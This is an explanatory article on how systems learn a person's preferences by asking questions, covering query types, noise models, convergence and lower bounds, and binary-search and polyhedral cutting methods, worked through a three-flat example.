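# Choosing Questions to Learn a Person's Preferences: Selection Criteria, Convergence Guarantees and Robustness to Error

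## How a system learns preferences by asking questions

Interactive preference elicitation means learning what a person values by asking questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The purpose is usually to make a decision, such as which flat to rent, which medical test to have or which laptop to buy. Researchers describe a person's values by a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. A program that had this function could pick the option with the highest number. But people find their own utilities hard to state, and answering each question (called a "query" in the field) takes time and attention. Much of the theory is therefore about which query to ask next and when to stop.

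Choosing questions carefully can greatly reduce the number a person has to answer. Comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 judgments (*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, 2026). Someone who answers consistently and wants only the best option can find it in 14, by comparing the current favourite with each new option in turn. If the options also share features, so that one answer gives information about many of them, the number can fall further.

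### Origins

Decision analysts help people choose under uncertainty by writing down probabilities and utilities. They took their main measurement method, offering a person gambles and seeing which ones they accept, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Marketing researchers developed conjoint analysis, in which customers choose among product profiles and an analyst infers from the choices how much each feature matters to them. Medical researchers later adopted the same technique under the name discrete choice experiment, and *When outcome is a balance* notes that it came from marketing.

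The adaptive, probabilistic version of the problem dates from around 2000. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing, where a patient weighs the risk of miscarriage against knowing whether the fetus has a chromosomal abnormality. Their decision model had more than 70 possible outcomes even after they excluded the impossible and very unlikely ones, far too many to ask about one by one. Clinicians often avoided this problem by using one utility function for everybody, which is why all women above 35 received the same advice. The researchers instead treated the patient's utility function as a random variable. They proposed to estimate its distribution from databases of other people's utilities, and to ask each new patient the question expected to improve the decision most.

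Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, added an explicit price for each question, to cover the mental burden and the time it takes, and treated the whole interview as one planning problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of acting step by step when the thing that matters, here the utility function, stays hidden.)

### The loop

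Nearly every method since then runs the same cycle, which Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, set out in roughly this form:

1. Write down a belief about the person's utility function, meaning a record of which functions are possible and perhaps how probable each one is.
2. Choose a query and ask it.
3. Observe the answer.
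4. Update the belief.
5. If a stopping condition holds, recommend the option that comes out best under the current belief. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Systems differ in when they stop asking questions. Chajewska and colleagues stopped when the expected loss fell below a threshold fixed in advance. Expected loss is the average amount of utility the person would give up by accepting the current recommendation instead of their true favourite. In Boutilier's formulation, the system asks a question only if the expected benefit justifies asking it. Sometimes the person ends the session after finding something they like.

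Methods differ most in step 2. Some narrow down the possible utility functions as fast as they can, while others aim only for a good final recommendation. The rule for choosing a question can be very simple. The method in the 2026 decision-support study re-ranks the options after every answer, then asks about the first pair in the new ranking that the person has not yet compared. Many working systems do less than that. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews methods in its own subfield of engineering design and optimisation and finds only two that consider uncertainty when choosing a question. The rest ask at random, show a varied sample, or keep asking about the current best solution.

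### Three flats and one unknown number

Suppose a person is looking for a flat and cares about two things, a short commute and a low rent. Score each flat from 0 to 1 on both, with c for the commute and r for the rent, where 1 is best. A linear utility function multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

u = w·c + (1 − w)·r

The weight w measures how much the commute matters to the person relative to the rent, from 0 (the person ignores the commute) to 1 (the person ignores the rent). The person can choose from three flats.

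| Flat | c | r | Utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | w is above 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | w is below 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | w is between 0.4 and 0.6 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Flat C is worth 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 for any w. Flat A is worth more than C when w is above 0.6, and flat B is worth more than C when 1 − w is above 0.6, that is, when w is below 0.4.

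A person's choice between two flats therefore shows whether w is above or below some threshold. A person who prefers A to B has w above 0.5, one who prefers A to C has w above 0.6, and one who prefers C to B has w above 0.4. With more attributes there are more weights, and the threshold becomes a plane dividing the space of weights, but each choice still shows which side the person's weights are on.

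The two weights amount to one unknown number because choices reveal a linear utility function only up to scale. Someone with weights 3 and 1 ranks every pair of flats exactly as someone with weights 0.75 and 0.25 does, so no comparison could tell them apart, and the analyst can simply make the weights sum to one. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the ranking either. The 0.6 for flat C therefore has meaning only relative to the other utilities on the same scale, and is not an amount of satisfaction.

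A linear utility function is convenient, but it rules out some preferences in advance. If C had scored 0.45 on both commute and rent, no value of w would have made it the best flat, although a person who can't stand either a long commute or a high rent might well choose it. Viappiani and Boutilier allow several other forms, such as one in which options lose value the further they are from an ideal point. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) gives a practical reason why linear functions remain the norm in problems with very many possible solutions: the optimisation software often cannot handle anything else. It is also uncertain whether people have a fixed utility function of any form.

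### Kinds of query and their cost

The most common query is the pairwise comparison, "do you prefer A or B?". *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010) uses only these queries because they are easy for people to answer, and harder questions bring noisier answers.

In a choice query, the person sees a larger set of options and picks their favourite. Picking one of k options reveals k − 1 comparisons, since the person prefers the chosen option to each of the others. With three flats, one question is enough to find the favourite. Nobody can answer that question for three thousand flats, so the analyst has to decide which handful to show.

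One small study gives no sign that a bigger question is always harder to answer. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 paid participants used several kinds of feedback to guide a search for a magazine cover photo. On a five-point scale of mental effort, they rated full ranking at 2.25, pairwise comparison at 2.75 and partial ranking at 3.00. They gave the highest rating, 3.75, to a new method in which they set numerical targets and limits with sliders.

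Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, ran a larger study in which 360 people judged text summaries and colour-corrected images through six interfaces. They favoured lists on which people can also mark how far apart the items are, because such a list conveys more than a single rating or a single choice. However, they warn that longer lists add to the workload and may lead to mistakes. How an analyst presents the options matters too. In *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, a single choice between descriptions of health and lifespan typically took 11 to 18 seconds, depending on the version of the task.

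In a bound query, the system asks whether one option is worth more to the person than a fixed level, such as 0.7. In practice the level is often a price. For flat A, the question is whether w exceeds 0.7, which no comparison among the three flats can test. But the person needs a sense of the scale to answer, and Ou and colleagues cite evidence that people are bad at such absolute judgments.

The standard gamble avoids this by building the scale into the question. The person chooses between an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the lottery is worth p, so the utility of the certain outcome is the value of p at which the person is indifferent. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes a patient who is indifferent between staying ill and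 a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full health and a 0.2 chance of death, so the illness has utility 0.8. For the flats, the person would choose between A and a lottery that gives a flat scoring 1 on both counts with probability p and a flat scoring 0 on both otherwise. A person who chooses A has w above p.

This question takes a lot of time and effort to answer. In the medical version that Chajewska and colleagues describe, an interviewer asks people to imagine a pill that cures them with probability p and otherwise kills them painlessly, then repeats the question with new values of p until they change their mind. People need training first, and a significant share still give inconsistent answers. They also get tired, and the result depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values of p. The time trade-off, a related method, searches for a point of indifference in the same way,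 using questions about how many years of life a person would give up for better health. Each task took a median of 94 seconds in the Japanese survey in *Health state utility values for metastatic pancreatic cancer*. Chajewska and colleagues kept the gamble but did not search for the point of indifference. They asked about one outcome at one value of p, updated their estimate of the person's preferences, and then usually moved on to a different outcome.

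### From utility to answers

To learn from an answer, the analyst needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for every utility function the person might have. Viappiani and Boutilier compare three such models that cover most of the literature.

Under the noiseless model, the person always picks the option with the highest utility. Unless options tie for the highest utility, that answer has probability 1 and every other answer has probability 0.

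Under constant noise, a person choosing among k options picks each inferior option with the same small probability β, however bad it is, and picks the best option with probability 1 − (k − 1)β. With two options, the error rate is therefore β, which is below one half. Boutilier's 2002 model is similar, but has one fixed error rate for answering yes wrongly and another for answering no wrongly.

Logistic noise makes errors depend on how close the options are. For a pair it is the Bradley-Terry model:

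P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ[u(A) − u(B)]))

The parameter γ sets how sensitive the person's choices are to differences in utility. When two options have equal utility, the person is equally likely to choose either. When the utilities differ by 1/γ, they choose the lower-utility option about 27% of the time, and when the difference is 5/γ, less than 1% of the time. With more than two options, the probability of choosing an option with utility u is e^(γu) divided by the sum of e^(γu) over all the options.

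A flat-hunter with w = 0.9 and γ = 5 gives the wrong answer 2% of the time when choosing between A and B, whose utilities differ by 0.8, and 18% of the time when choosing between A and C, whose utilities differ by only 0.3. A constant-noise model would assign both questions the same error rate. The logistic model seems more realistic here, since Chajewska and colleagues report that answers to gambles are most reliable far from the point of indifference and least reliable around it. The logistic model also leaves the scale of the utilities undetermined, because doubling every utility and halving γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Answers alone therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful answering.

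Researchers still assume constant noise because it simplifies the arithmetic. Guo and Sanner also chose a response model that made computation easier. They assumed that a person reports indifference when two options' utilities lie within a small margin and otherwise names the better option, which allowed fast approximate updates. They then deliberately tested the method on simulated users who violated this assumption by answering according to a Bradley-Terry rule.

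### Two ways to hold a belief

If answers contain no errors, the analyst can keep the set of all utility functions consistent with every answer so far, called the version space. For the flats, this set starts as the interval from 0 to 1, and each answer removes part of it. This approach needs no guess about which weights are likely, and updating the set means adding one more constraint. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) works this way, and its first assumption is that one true utility function exists and no error occurs anywhere in the process.

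The alternative is a posterior, a probability distribution over utility functions given the answers so far. It starts as the prior, the distribution before any answer. After each answer, the system updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each w by the probability that a person with that w would have given that answer, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Under the noiseless model, this just restricts the prior to the version space. Under the other two models, no answer completely rules out any w.

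A version space and a posterior handle a mistaken answer differently. Suppose the true weight w is 0.3, so the person likes B best, then C, then A. Asked about A and B, he misreads the listing and says A. He then answers truthfully that he prefers C to A, and B to C. Treated as constraints, the three answers require w to be above 0.5, below 0.6 and below 0.4. No number satisfies all three, so the version space is empty and the system has nothing to recommend. After the same answers, a posterior that starts uniform and allows for 10% error gives a probability of 0.72 that w is below 0.4, and it correctly recommends B.

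Using a posterior also has drawbacks, because someone has to supply the prior and the computation grows with each question. When Boutilier started with a bell-shaped distribution, each answer doubled the number of pieces in it, so he fitted a simpler distribution in its place. Approximation is still the usual solution. *Preference Construction* (2025) replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a manageable family after each round of comparisons.

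### One answer, with and without error

The loop starts with the system treating every w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average w is 0.5, so A and B each have an expected utility of 0.5, and C has 0.6. The system therefore recommends C, even though C is the least likely of the three to be the best flat, with probability 0.2 against 0.4 for each of the others. C is the safe choice because its utility is never more than 0.4 below that of the best flat.

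The system asks "A or B?" and the person says A. If answers are always correct, w is now uniform between 0.5 and 1. If 10% of answers are wrong, w is above 0.5 with probability 0.9 and below 0.5 with probability 0.1.

| | Before asking | After "A", no error | After "A", 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average w | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Expected utility of B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
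| Expected utility of C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability that A is best | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probability that B is best | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Probability that C is best | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Entropy measures how much uncertainty an answer removes. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p·log₂ p, in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty, 0.47 for a 90–10 split. Before the question, which half of the interval held w was a fair coin. An error-free answer takes that from 1 bit to 0. An answer with a 10% error rate takes it only to 0.47, and so delivers 0.53 bits, little more than half as much. (For w itself, which varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum, and the two falls come out the same.)

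Both updates switch the recommendation from C to A. Before any question, recommending C had an expected loss of 0.16. After the answer, recommending A has an expected loss of 0.01 if the person never errs and 0.06 if one answer in ten is wrong. With a threshold of 0.05, the loop that assumes no errors stops after this one question, while the loop that allows for errors continues to another.

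## What convergence means and how few questions could suffice

In the flat-hunting example, the system that assumed no errors stopped after one question because its expected loss was only 0.01. Its estimate of the person's preferences was still imprecise, because any w from 0.5 to 1 fitted the answer. The commute could matter as much as the rent, or be the only thing that mattered. Whether one question was enough depends on what the system is meant to learn.

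### Weights, predictions and recommendations

A system can aim to recover the weights, to predict further answers, or to recommend a good option. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) measures error in the weights by the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors. It measures prediction error by the probability that the estimated and true utility functions give different rankings of a pair drawn at random from some source. For a recommendation, the natural measure is how much less the person values the recommended option than their favourite.

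Suppose the person says they prefer A to C, so w is above 0.6. Flat A is then the best of the three, so recommending it has zero loss. The system can also predict every comparison among the three flats, since C is worth 0.6 and B less than 0.4. But its best estimate of w, the midpoint 0.8, may be off by as much as 0.2. Asking more about these flats won't improve this estimate, because the system can already predict the answers.

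This ignorance does no harm until a new flat comes up. Flat D scores 0.8 on both commute and rent, so it is worth 0.8 to everybody. The person would prefer D to A if w is below 0.8, and A to D if w is above 0.8, but the system cannot predict which. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, faced this problem when they asked people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. The set of feasible policies changes with the supply of donors and with clinical practice, and a small loss on one set of options does not generally guarantee a small loss on another, so they set out to learn the weights.

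Accurate weights are enough for the other two purposes. Suppose every estimated utility is within ε of the true one. The estimate can be at most ε too high for the recommended option and ε too low for the favourite, so the recommended option is worse than the favourite by at most 2ε. Predictions can be wrong only for pairs whose true utilities differ by 2ε or less. Recovering the weights is therefore the most demanding aim, and it may take more questions than someone who needs a flat this month has to answer.

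### Four kinds of guarantee

The weakest guarantee is consistency, which means that the estimate approaches the truth as the number of questions grows without limit. Bayesian methods have a property of this kind, according to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. But a consistent method can still have a large error after 20 questions, or after 2,000.

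A convergence rate describes how fast the error falls, and proving one can be hard. The standard polyhedral method from conjoint analysis cuts the version space roughly in half with each question and works well in practice, but it has no proof of convergence. One reason is that two successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which makes the version space thinner but no shorter. The coordinate-wise method avoids this by asking questions in rounds, with all the cuts in a round at right angles to one another. For N weights that sum to one, each round has N − 1 questions and multiplies the radius of the smallest ball containing the version space by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). With six weights, every five questions reduce the radius by at least 10.5%.

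An analyst who knows the rate and the starting size can calculate before the interview how many questions will be enough. For six non-negative weights and a permitted error of 0.05, the coordinate-wise method's formula gives 165 questions, which is more than most people would sit through.

The fourth kind is a certificate, which the system computes afterwards from the answers it received. If no two points in the remaining version space are more than ε apart, any of them is within ε of the true weights, however the system chose its questions. But nobody knows in advance when the interview will end. Zilberstein and colleagues built a system that starts with a fast method offering only a certificate, then switches to a slower one with a proven limit on the expected number of questions if 30 questions are not enough. The 26 people who finished needed between 17 and 74 questions, 40 on average,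 to reach an error of 0.05. Those who gave up did so after about eight questions.

These guarantees depend on the assumptions about the answers. After the interview, each participant in the heart study answered ten more questions chosen at random, and the learned utility functions matched 75.8% of the answers. Many of the mismatches were close calls. But even excluding answers of "too close to call", 6.4% contradicted the learned function by more than 0.1 in utility, which is more than an error of 0.05 in the weights can explain. Some participants must have made mistakes or had preferences that no linear function describes.

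### Counting the possible answers

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no method can distinguish more than 2^Q cases with Q answers.

Suppose the system must find the single weight w to within 0.01. Fifty possible values can be spaced slightly more than 0.02 apart between 0 and 1. No estimate is within 0.01 of two of them, so the system needs a different estimate for each, and therefore at least 50 different sequences of answers. Five questions allow only 32 sequences and six allow 64, so the system needs at least six questions. Six are enough if it can make up flats to test any threshold, because halving the interval six times leaves a width of 1/64, and the midpoint is then within 0.008 of the true weight.

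Zilberstein and colleagues use the same argument, known as a packing argument, for d weights that sum to one. The candidates now occupy a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the number that fit grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d−1). Their participants could also answer "too close to call", so Q answers form up to 3^Q sequences. This number must be at least as large as the number of candidates:

3^Q ≥ constant × (1/ε)^(d−1)

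Taking logarithms shows that Q must be at least of the order of d·log(1/ε). This minimum grows slowly as ε shrinks. With six weights, each extra decimal place of accuracy adds about 17 yes-or-no questions. Some algorithms come close to this minimum when answers contain no errors.

The packing argument gives the rate of growth but not the constant. For the heart study, comparing volumes gives numbers. Covering all directions of six non-negative weights with balls of radius 0.05 takes at least 290,000 balls, so no method can guarantee that accuracy in fewer than 12 questions with three possible answers, or 19 with two. The participants' average of 40 questions is within a few times this minimum and far below the coordinate-wise method's guarantee of 165, though that guarantee uses a slightly different scale of error.

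### A limit on the average error

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, proved a similar limit for the average case. In their model a person's taste is an ideal point in d dimensions, and the person likes options less the further they are from it. Before any questions, the point is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. For any way of choosing questions and any way of estimating the point, the mean squared error after i answers satisfies

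mean squared error ≥ d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

The proof starts with a uniform distribution over a cube of volume 1, which has entropy 0. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and halving the volume lowers it by one bit. Each answer lowers the expected entropy by at most one bit, so after i answers it is at least −i. Among all distributions with a given spread, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. A distribution with entropy −i therefore has at least as much spread as a normal distribution with the same entropy, and the formula gives this minimum as a squared distance.

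For d = 6 and i = 30, the factor 2^(−10) is 1/1024 and the bound is 0.00034. Its square root, a typical distance from the truth, is 0.019. With no questions, guessing the centre of the cube gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and a typical distance of 0.71. Thirty answers can therefore reduce the typical error by a factor of about 38 at most, and every six further answers can at best halve it.

An ideal interviewer could get close to this bound. If answers contain no errors and the interviewer can invent any options, 30 questions are enough to halve the range of each of the six coordinates five times. This leaves each range 1/32 wide and gives a mean squared error of 0.00049. Noisy answers carry less than one bit each, so the bound still holds but is harder to approach.

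Canal and colleagues also point out that a small remaining volume is necessary for a small error but does not ensure it. In two dimensions, a strip 1 long and 0.0001 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.01. The square determines both coordinates to within 0.01, while the strip leaves one of them almost completely unknown. Nearly parallel cuts cause the same problem for the polyhedral method.

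### When the options are fixed

These minimums depend on each question splitting the remaining possibilities about evenly. A system that can only ask about existing options may have no question that does this.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how many comparisons it takes to learn a person's complete ranking of n options, which predicts their answer to every comparison between those options. If any ranking is possible, 100 options have 100! rankings, and telling them apart takes at least 525 comparisons. If the options are points in a plane and the person ranks them by distance from an ideal point, only about 12 million rankings are possible and the minimum drops to 24. In d dimensions, the minimum grows like 2d·log₂ n.

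That minimum is not always attainable. Even in the plane, the options can be arranged so that one ranking corresponds to a region of ideal points with n − 1 sides. Confirming this ranking takes one comparison per side, or 99 for 100 options. Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements atypical and prove that a simple adaptive method needs only a constant multiple of d·log n comparisons on average. The method goes through the pairs in order and skips any whose answer follows from earlier ones.

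Choosing comparisons at random does far worse. The 100 options form 4,950 pairs, and by Jamieson and Nowak's formula, 3,500 randomly chosen pairs have at most an even chance of determining the ranking when the options are points in a plane. The random sample must include every pair whose dividing line borders the region containing the person's ideal point.

Finding only the best option can take very few answers. "A over C" alone proves that A is the best of the three original flats. Proving that C is best takes two answers, one against A and one against B. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to enormous sets of options. Suppose each option is a bundle of items, and its utility is the sum of the items' values. Twenty items form about a million bundles, but for n items, the number of comparisons needed to find the best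 available bundle grows only as n², apart from logarithmic factors, even if the system can compare only available bundles. This works because knowing the order of a few bundles rules out many others. Working out which bundles are ruled out may still take a computer exponential time.

### Why some structure is necessary

The results so far assume a linear utility function or an ideal point. A weaker assumption is that the utility function is monotone, meaning that improving an option on any attribute never makes it worse. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that, under this assumption alone, finding the option with the highest total utility for two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

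The proof uses options that have the same positive score on exactly half of the attributes and zero on the rest. With 20 attributes there are 184,756 such options. None of them is at least as good as another on every attribute, so monotonicity doesn't restrict which ones a person finds acceptable. Each of the two people may accept any set of these options, and learning whether any option is acceptable to both takes communication proportional to the number of options. Even with one person, the search can be long. If that person accepts just one option and is indifferent among the others, each comparison checks only two candidates, so the search may take about 92,000 questions.

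The difficulty is that an answer about one option has no implications for the others. The number of options is not the obstacle, since a million bundles were manageable. Still, the proof assumes all-or-nothing preferences and applies only to finding an exact maximum, so it doesn't rule out finding a nearly best option for people whose preferences change gradually. A linear function is one way to link answers about different options, and it did reasonably well in the heart study. Among the 13 participants who explained their choices in words, it predicted 82.3% of the additional answers correctly, compared with 79.2% for the best of several predictors that used language models to read the explanations.

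### Comparisons that somebody else chose

Often a system learns passively, from comparisons it did not choose, such as a record of past purchases. Passive learning is good enough for prediction if the answers contain no errors. Ge and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to predict further answers from the same source grows only in proportion to the number of weights and to one over the permitted error rate.

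They prove that passive data can be insufficient to learn the weights themselves, however much of it there is and even if every answer is correct. In their counterexample, one option in every pair is better on all attributes. Suppose the record contains only pairs like flat E, which scores 0.9 for commute and 0.5 for rent, and flat F, which scores 0.4 on both. Everyone prefers E, whatever their w, so someone who cares only about the commute and someone who cares only about the rent always give identical answers. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Predictions for such pairs are still perfect, because every possible w gives the right answer.

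Errors can help us learn w. Under logistic noise, the error rate depends on the difference in utility, which for these two flats is 0.1 + 0.4w. With γ = 5, a person with w = 0 picks the worse flat 38% of the time and a person with w = 1 only 8% of the time, so we can infer w from how often the person errs over many answers. Ge and colleagues explain that a precise noise model adds information to each answer. They extend an earlier result that, for Bradley-Terry and similar models, passive data can identify the weights if the pairs differ in enough directions.

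But this information comes from an assumption about how people make mistakes. If someone picks E 77% of the time, the data fit both w = 0.35 with γ = 5 and w = 0.75 with γ = 3. Choices between varied pairs would distinguish these explanations if γ were the same for every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some pairs than to others and who may lean towards one answer by default. In that case, any set of utilities can reproduce any observed choice frequencies exactly, given suitable values for attention and default leanings. Collecting more passive data or using a larger model therefore can't identify the true utilities.

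If answers are error-free, choosing the questions removes the obstacle that Ge and colleagues identified. Instead of E and F, the system shows two flats, one with the better commute and the other with the better rent, and sets their scores so that the threshold falls in the middle of the remaining range of w. Either answer then rules out half of the range. With m weights, Ge and colleagues repeat this along each of m − 1 directions and recover all the weights to within ε after on the order of m·log(√m/ε) questions. The system must be able to construct options with whatever scores it needs, which is easy for imaginary flats but much harder for pieces of text, for example.

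## Halving the set of possible utility functions

A system that can invent flats can always place the threshold in the middle of the remaining range of w, so each answer halves the range. With several weights or a fixed list of flats, a question that halves the remaining possibilities is harder to find and may not exist. Most methods for finding such questions start by assuming that the person never gives a wrong answer.

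### Generalized binary search

Suppose the system has a finite list of candidate utility functions, or hypotheses, and each hypothesis predicts an answer to every question. Generalized binary search selects the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. It then deletes every hypothesis whose prediction contradicts the person's answer, and repeats until one is left.

With the three flats, questions can distinguish only four groups of weights, one for each ranking that a linear utility function allows.

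| Range of w | Ranking | "A or B?" | "A or C?" | "B or C?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | B, C, A | B | C | B |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | C, B, A | B | C | C |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| above 0.6 | A, C, B | A | A | C |

The system first asks "A or B?" because this question splits the four rankings two against two, while the others split them three against one. If the person says A, it then asks "A or C?", and if B, it asks "B or C?". Two answers always identify the ranking, and no method can distinguish four cases with fewer.

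However, if the person only wants to know which flat is best, it is better to start with the less even question, "A or C?". If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the person says A with probability 0.4, which ends the search. Otherwise, "B or C?" identifies the best flat. This takes 1.6 questions on average, while starting with "A or B?" always takes two. The even split guarantees the whole ranking within two questions, but some of that information isn't needed to choose a flat.

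Even for learning the whole ranking, the most even split is not always the best first question. Starting with "A or C?" takes only 1.8 questions on average, although it sometimes takes three. Finding the best complete plan is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With N hypotheses, however, generalized binary search needs at most about log N times as many questions as the best plan.

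### When the number of questions grows only logarithmically

Repeatedly halving a set of N hypotheses until one remains takes about log₂ N questions. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives two conditions under which generalized binary search needs at most a constant multiple of log₂ N questions.

The first condition concerns how evenly each hypothesis's predictions are split between the two possible answers. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1 and questions are drawn at random from a probability distribution, each hypothesis has an average predicted answer between −1 and +1. The coherence parameter c* measures how close to zero the best distribution can bring the averages of all hypotheses at once. If c* is 0, there is a distribution under which every hypothesis predicts each answer half the time.

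The second condition is that questions change gradually. Two questions are k-neighbours if at most k hypotheses predict different answers to them. The problem is k-neighbourly if a chain of k-neighbours connects every pair of questions.

Questions of the form "is w above t?" satisfy both conditions. As t rises from 0 to 1, the hypotheses switch from yes to no one at a time, so k is 1. An equal mixture of t = 0 and t = 1 gives every hypothesis an average answer of zero, so c* is 0.

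Together the conditions ensure that some question splits the remaining hypotheses fairly evenly, unless few hypotheses remain. Suppose every question splits them unevenly. The balance condition prevents a large majority from predicting the same answer to every question, so a large majority must predict yes for some questions and no for others. On the path from a question of the first kind to one of the second, the majority must switch from yes to no in a single step. But one step changes the predictions of at most k hypotheses, so this can happen only when few hypotheses remain. At that stage the system can still remove at least one hypothesis with each question.

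From this argument Nowak derives a limit on the number of questions:

number of questions ≤ log N / log(1/λ), rounded up, where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2)

If c* is 0 and k is 1, then λ is 2/3 and the limit is about 1.71·log₂ N. This is 18 questions for a thousand hypotheses, compared with a minimum of 10, and 35 for a million, compared with 20. λ is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because an answer may remove only one hypothesis when three remain.

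Without these conditions, the search can be as slow as checking the hypotheses one by one. In Nowak's example, each hypothesis predicts yes only within its own interval, and the intervals don't overlap. Similarly, suppose a person would live in exactly one of 50 districts, and a system can ask about only one district at a time. All but one of the hypotheses predict no to any given question, c* is 1 − 2/N, and the search may take 49 questions. If the system can ask about groups of districts, such as "is it one of these 25?", six questions are enough.

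Comparisons under a linear utility function work much better if the system can construct any options it likes. Swapping the two options reverses every hypothesis's answer, so c* is 0. Gradually changing the options' scores turns one question into another, and the hypotheses' answers change one at a time, so k is 1. The limit of 1.71·log₂ N questions then holds for any number of attributes. More attributes still require more questions, because covering the possible weights to a given accuracy takes more hypotheses, which increases N.

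A fixed list of options can remove this advantage. Suppose a laptop has 32 features, and the buyer cares about only one of them. The shop sells a standard model and 32 special ones, each slightly better than the standard on one feature and slightly worse on all the others. A comparison between two of these models tests at most two features, so the search may take 16 questions. If the system could design a laptop that was good on half the features and compare it with one good on the other half, five questions would be enough.

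Finding the most even split is also impractical when there are many hypotheses. The system must consider every question that divides them differently, and for N hypotheses that are linear functions of d attributes, the number of such questions grows roughly like N^d. With six attributes and a million hypotheses, there are too many to list.

### Cutting a continuous set of weights

An alternative is to represent the version space as a geometric shape. Each comparison cuts the shape along the plane of weights that give the two options equal utility (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions), and the person's answer determines which side to keep. The version space is always convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

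If the cut passes through the centre of gravity, neither part can be very small. The centre of gravity is a balance point, so a small part can balance a large one only by reaching further from the cut. In a convex shape, a part that reaches far must widen steadily towards the cut. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that the most uneven split occurs when a cone is cut parallel to its base, which leaves the tip with a fraction (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of the volume in n dimensions. This fraction is one half in one dimension, 44% in two, and never less than 1/e, about 37%.

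Six weights that sum to one have five dimensions, so either answer to a question removes at least 40% of the volume. After 30 questions, at most about one five-millionth of the original volume remains. If the version space kept its shape, it would then be about 1/22 of its original width. But it may become long and thin, so the bound on volume doesn't limit the error in the weights.

The centre of gravity is also slow to compute when there are many weights, so most practical methods use the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances to all the boundaries. After the answer "A" to "A or B?", the boundaries for w are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the product w(w − 0.5)(1 − w) is largest at w = 0.79. This is slightly above the remaining interval's midpoint of 0.75 because the product still includes the distance to the old boundary at 0, which no longer restricts w. A cut at 0.79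 splits the interval 58 to 42, which is close enough to half.

The choice of centre leaves open the direction of the cut. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method*, describe how the standard polyhedral method, which Toubia and colleagues developed for conjoint analysis, chooses it:

1. Find the analytic centre, fit an ellipsoid around the version space, and take its longest axis.
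2. Find the two points where this axis meets the boundary of the version space. They represent two customers whose tastes fit all the answers so far but differ greatly.
3. For each of these customers, find the product they would like best among those whose utility at the centre is below some cap.
4. Ask the real customer to choose between the two products.

A customer at the centre would find the two products about equally good, so the cut passes close to the centre. It also runs roughly across the longest axis, which is the direction of greatest uncertainty. However, the cut depends on which products solve the two optimisation problems in step 3, so it may not be perpendicular to the axis. As a result, successive cuts can end up nearly parallel.

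For their rounds of perpendicular cuts, Wei and colleagues choose the cuts first and then calculate a pair of products that produces each one. All the cuts in a round pass through the centre of the smallest ball containing the version space. In two dimensions, this ball is a disc, and two perpendicular cuts leave at most a quarter of it, which fits into a disc with 0.71 times the radius.

A cut depends only on the direction of the difference between the two products, so the analyst can choose a pair that is easy to compare. Scores of (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4) produce the same cut as (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1), but most people would find the first pair easier to compare.

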